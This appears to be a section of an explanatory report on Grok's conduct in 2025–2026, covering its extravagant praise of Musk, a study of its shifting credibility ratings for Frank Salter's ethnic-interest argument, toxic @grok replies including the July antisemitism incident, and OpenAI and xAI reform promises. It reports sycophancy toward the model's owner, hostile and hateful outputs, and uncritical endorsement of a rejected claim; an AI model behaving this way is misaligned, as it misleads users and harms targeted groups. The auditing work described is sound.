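In November 2025, @grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. When users asked for comparisons, it ranked him above the basketball player LeBron James for fitness and placed him among the greatest minds in history. Musk said people had manipulated it with adversarial prompts. Users had competed to get the silliest answer, as they had in July, but manipulation alone doesn't explain why Grok so readily exaggerated in its owner's favour. Training to favour Musk or an instruction about him could have produced the same answers, and outsiders couldn't tell which from the posts.

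### An unannounced change to Grok

Grok had changed earlier that month, but few people noticed. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) began their study, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, after @grok cited Frank Salter, a writer popular on the far right. Salter starts from accepted ideas about why animals help their relatives and argues that ethnic groups have a genetic interest in keeping migrants out. Mainstream evolutionary biologists reject his argument because people within an ethnic group differ genetically about as much as people in different groups.

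The researchers asked chatbots from four companies to rate the scientific credibility of a statement based on Salter's argument, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also asked about one well-established claim and one discredited claim, which every model rated correctly. Most of Grok's rivals gave the Salter statement between 15 and 45. Grok's average scores varied with the date, the model and how the researchers accessed it.

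| Date | Model | On the website | Through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October to 3 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 33.2, ranging from 10 to 92 | 24.8 |
| 8 to 11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 71.0 | 24.8 |
| 23 to 24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.7 | 74.8 |
| 14 to 15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.5 | 75.0 |

Within about a week, scores on the website went from erratic to steady approval, while the API score for Grok 4 didn't change. xAI documented no change, but Musk had shared a post on 7 November about an update to Grok's system prompts, which suggests new instructions caused the shift.

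But xAI may instead have started sending website users to a Fast model, which would fit the numbers at least as well as a change in its instructions. Grok 4 Fast, a quicker model, gave the statement exactly 70 in all 20 attempts through the API, very close to the website's new average. Scarso and colleagues include such switching among the possible causes. Fast models approved of the statement even through the API, where xAI's instructions for the website presumably didn't apply, so the approval probably came from their training, whatever happened on 7 November.

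Grok 4.1 Fast's high average was partly due to answering without reasoning first. When it reasoned, its average fell from 74.8 to 50.5, still higher than any rival's. The researchers set the API to return each model's most likely answer, so the near-identical scores across attempts are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem.

The website's low score in February is weak evidence of a repair. Grok answered 0 in 13 of 15 attempts and about 40 in the other two, without giving reasons. The reasoning versions gave more moderate scores and included explanations. Scarso and colleagues consider the zeros a breakdown rather than a judgement.

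The older Grok 3, which is what @grok called itself while praising Hitler in July, gave the statement 30, much like its rivals. This is weak evidence against the theory that xAI had already trained extremist sympathies into the July model, because it covers only one statement and the API version may have differed from the one on X.

### Grok's public replies

*@GrokSet*, the largest collection of @grok's posts, contains about 1.1 million posts by users and Grok from before and after the July incident, dating from March to early October 2025. A program flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, as toxic, and three people then read all 366. Most were obscene or insulting, and the program detected no threats or attacks on an ethnic or religious group.

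That last result can't be right for @grok as a whole, since its attacks on Jews made headlines around the world. X or xAI had probably deleted the worst posts before the researchers could collect them. The researchers also halved their sampling in July, to about 150 conversations every six hours, so the 16-hour incident would have supplied only about 400. They call their figure a lower bound and don't give separate rates for the months before and after the fix, so readers can't tell from it whether the fix worked.

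In most of the flagged replies, users had either asked Grok to play a character or sworn at it until it swore back. One insulting reply refers to "today, March 17", nearly four months before the faulty July update that xAI blamed, so Grok could already copy a hostile tone by then. Either the old instruction to match a post's tone was still in use in March, or Grok did so without it.

Grok didn't always go along with users. When one user asked how a cartoon character would deal with "jewish subversion", Grok described the character's courage and friendships, and dismissed the phrase as having no place in the story.

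Musk called Grok too eager to please in July 2025, but Pulipaka and colleagues found that by September 2026, Grok 4.6 gave way to users less often than most of its rivals. It was also by far the coldest model, failing to give proper support in 26.4% of the relevant scenarios, while no other model failed in more than 5.5%. The test used one-to-one conversations about everyday problems, so it doesn't show how @grok would behave in a thread full of neo-Nazis.

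### Which reforms lasted

Both companies kept the promises that are easiest to see.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI would test for sycophancy before a release | Kept, with scores for GPT-5 |
| OpenAI would offer a choice of personalities | Kept within months |
| OpenAI would announce even subtle updates | Partly kept: it documented the October update, but outside testers still met changes that they couldn't explain |
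| OpenAI would let faults of personality block a launch | Unclear, since OpenAI doesn't appear to have named a release that it held back for sycophancy |
| OpenAI would give more weight to long-term satisfaction | Unclear, and in October 2025 it was pursuing more daily users |
| xAI would publish @grok's instructions | Partly kept: it published the July corrections, but not the cause of the November change |
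| xAI would review changes to the prompt and monitor Grok more closely | Impossible to check from outside |

OpenAI's record is better than xAI's, because OpenAI measured the sycophancy it had missed and outsiders confirmed much of the improvement. Its harder promises were about what it would do when a flattering model was also popular. The first real test came in August, when OpenAI chose popularity and brought back GPT-4o, though it kept the less sycophantic GPT-5 as the default.

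If xAI moved website users to another model in November, its published instructions wouldn't have shown the change. Scarso and colleagues noticed only because they had happened to ask the same question a week earlier. They recommend that auditors test these products continuously, both on the website and through the API, and that companies disclose such changes.
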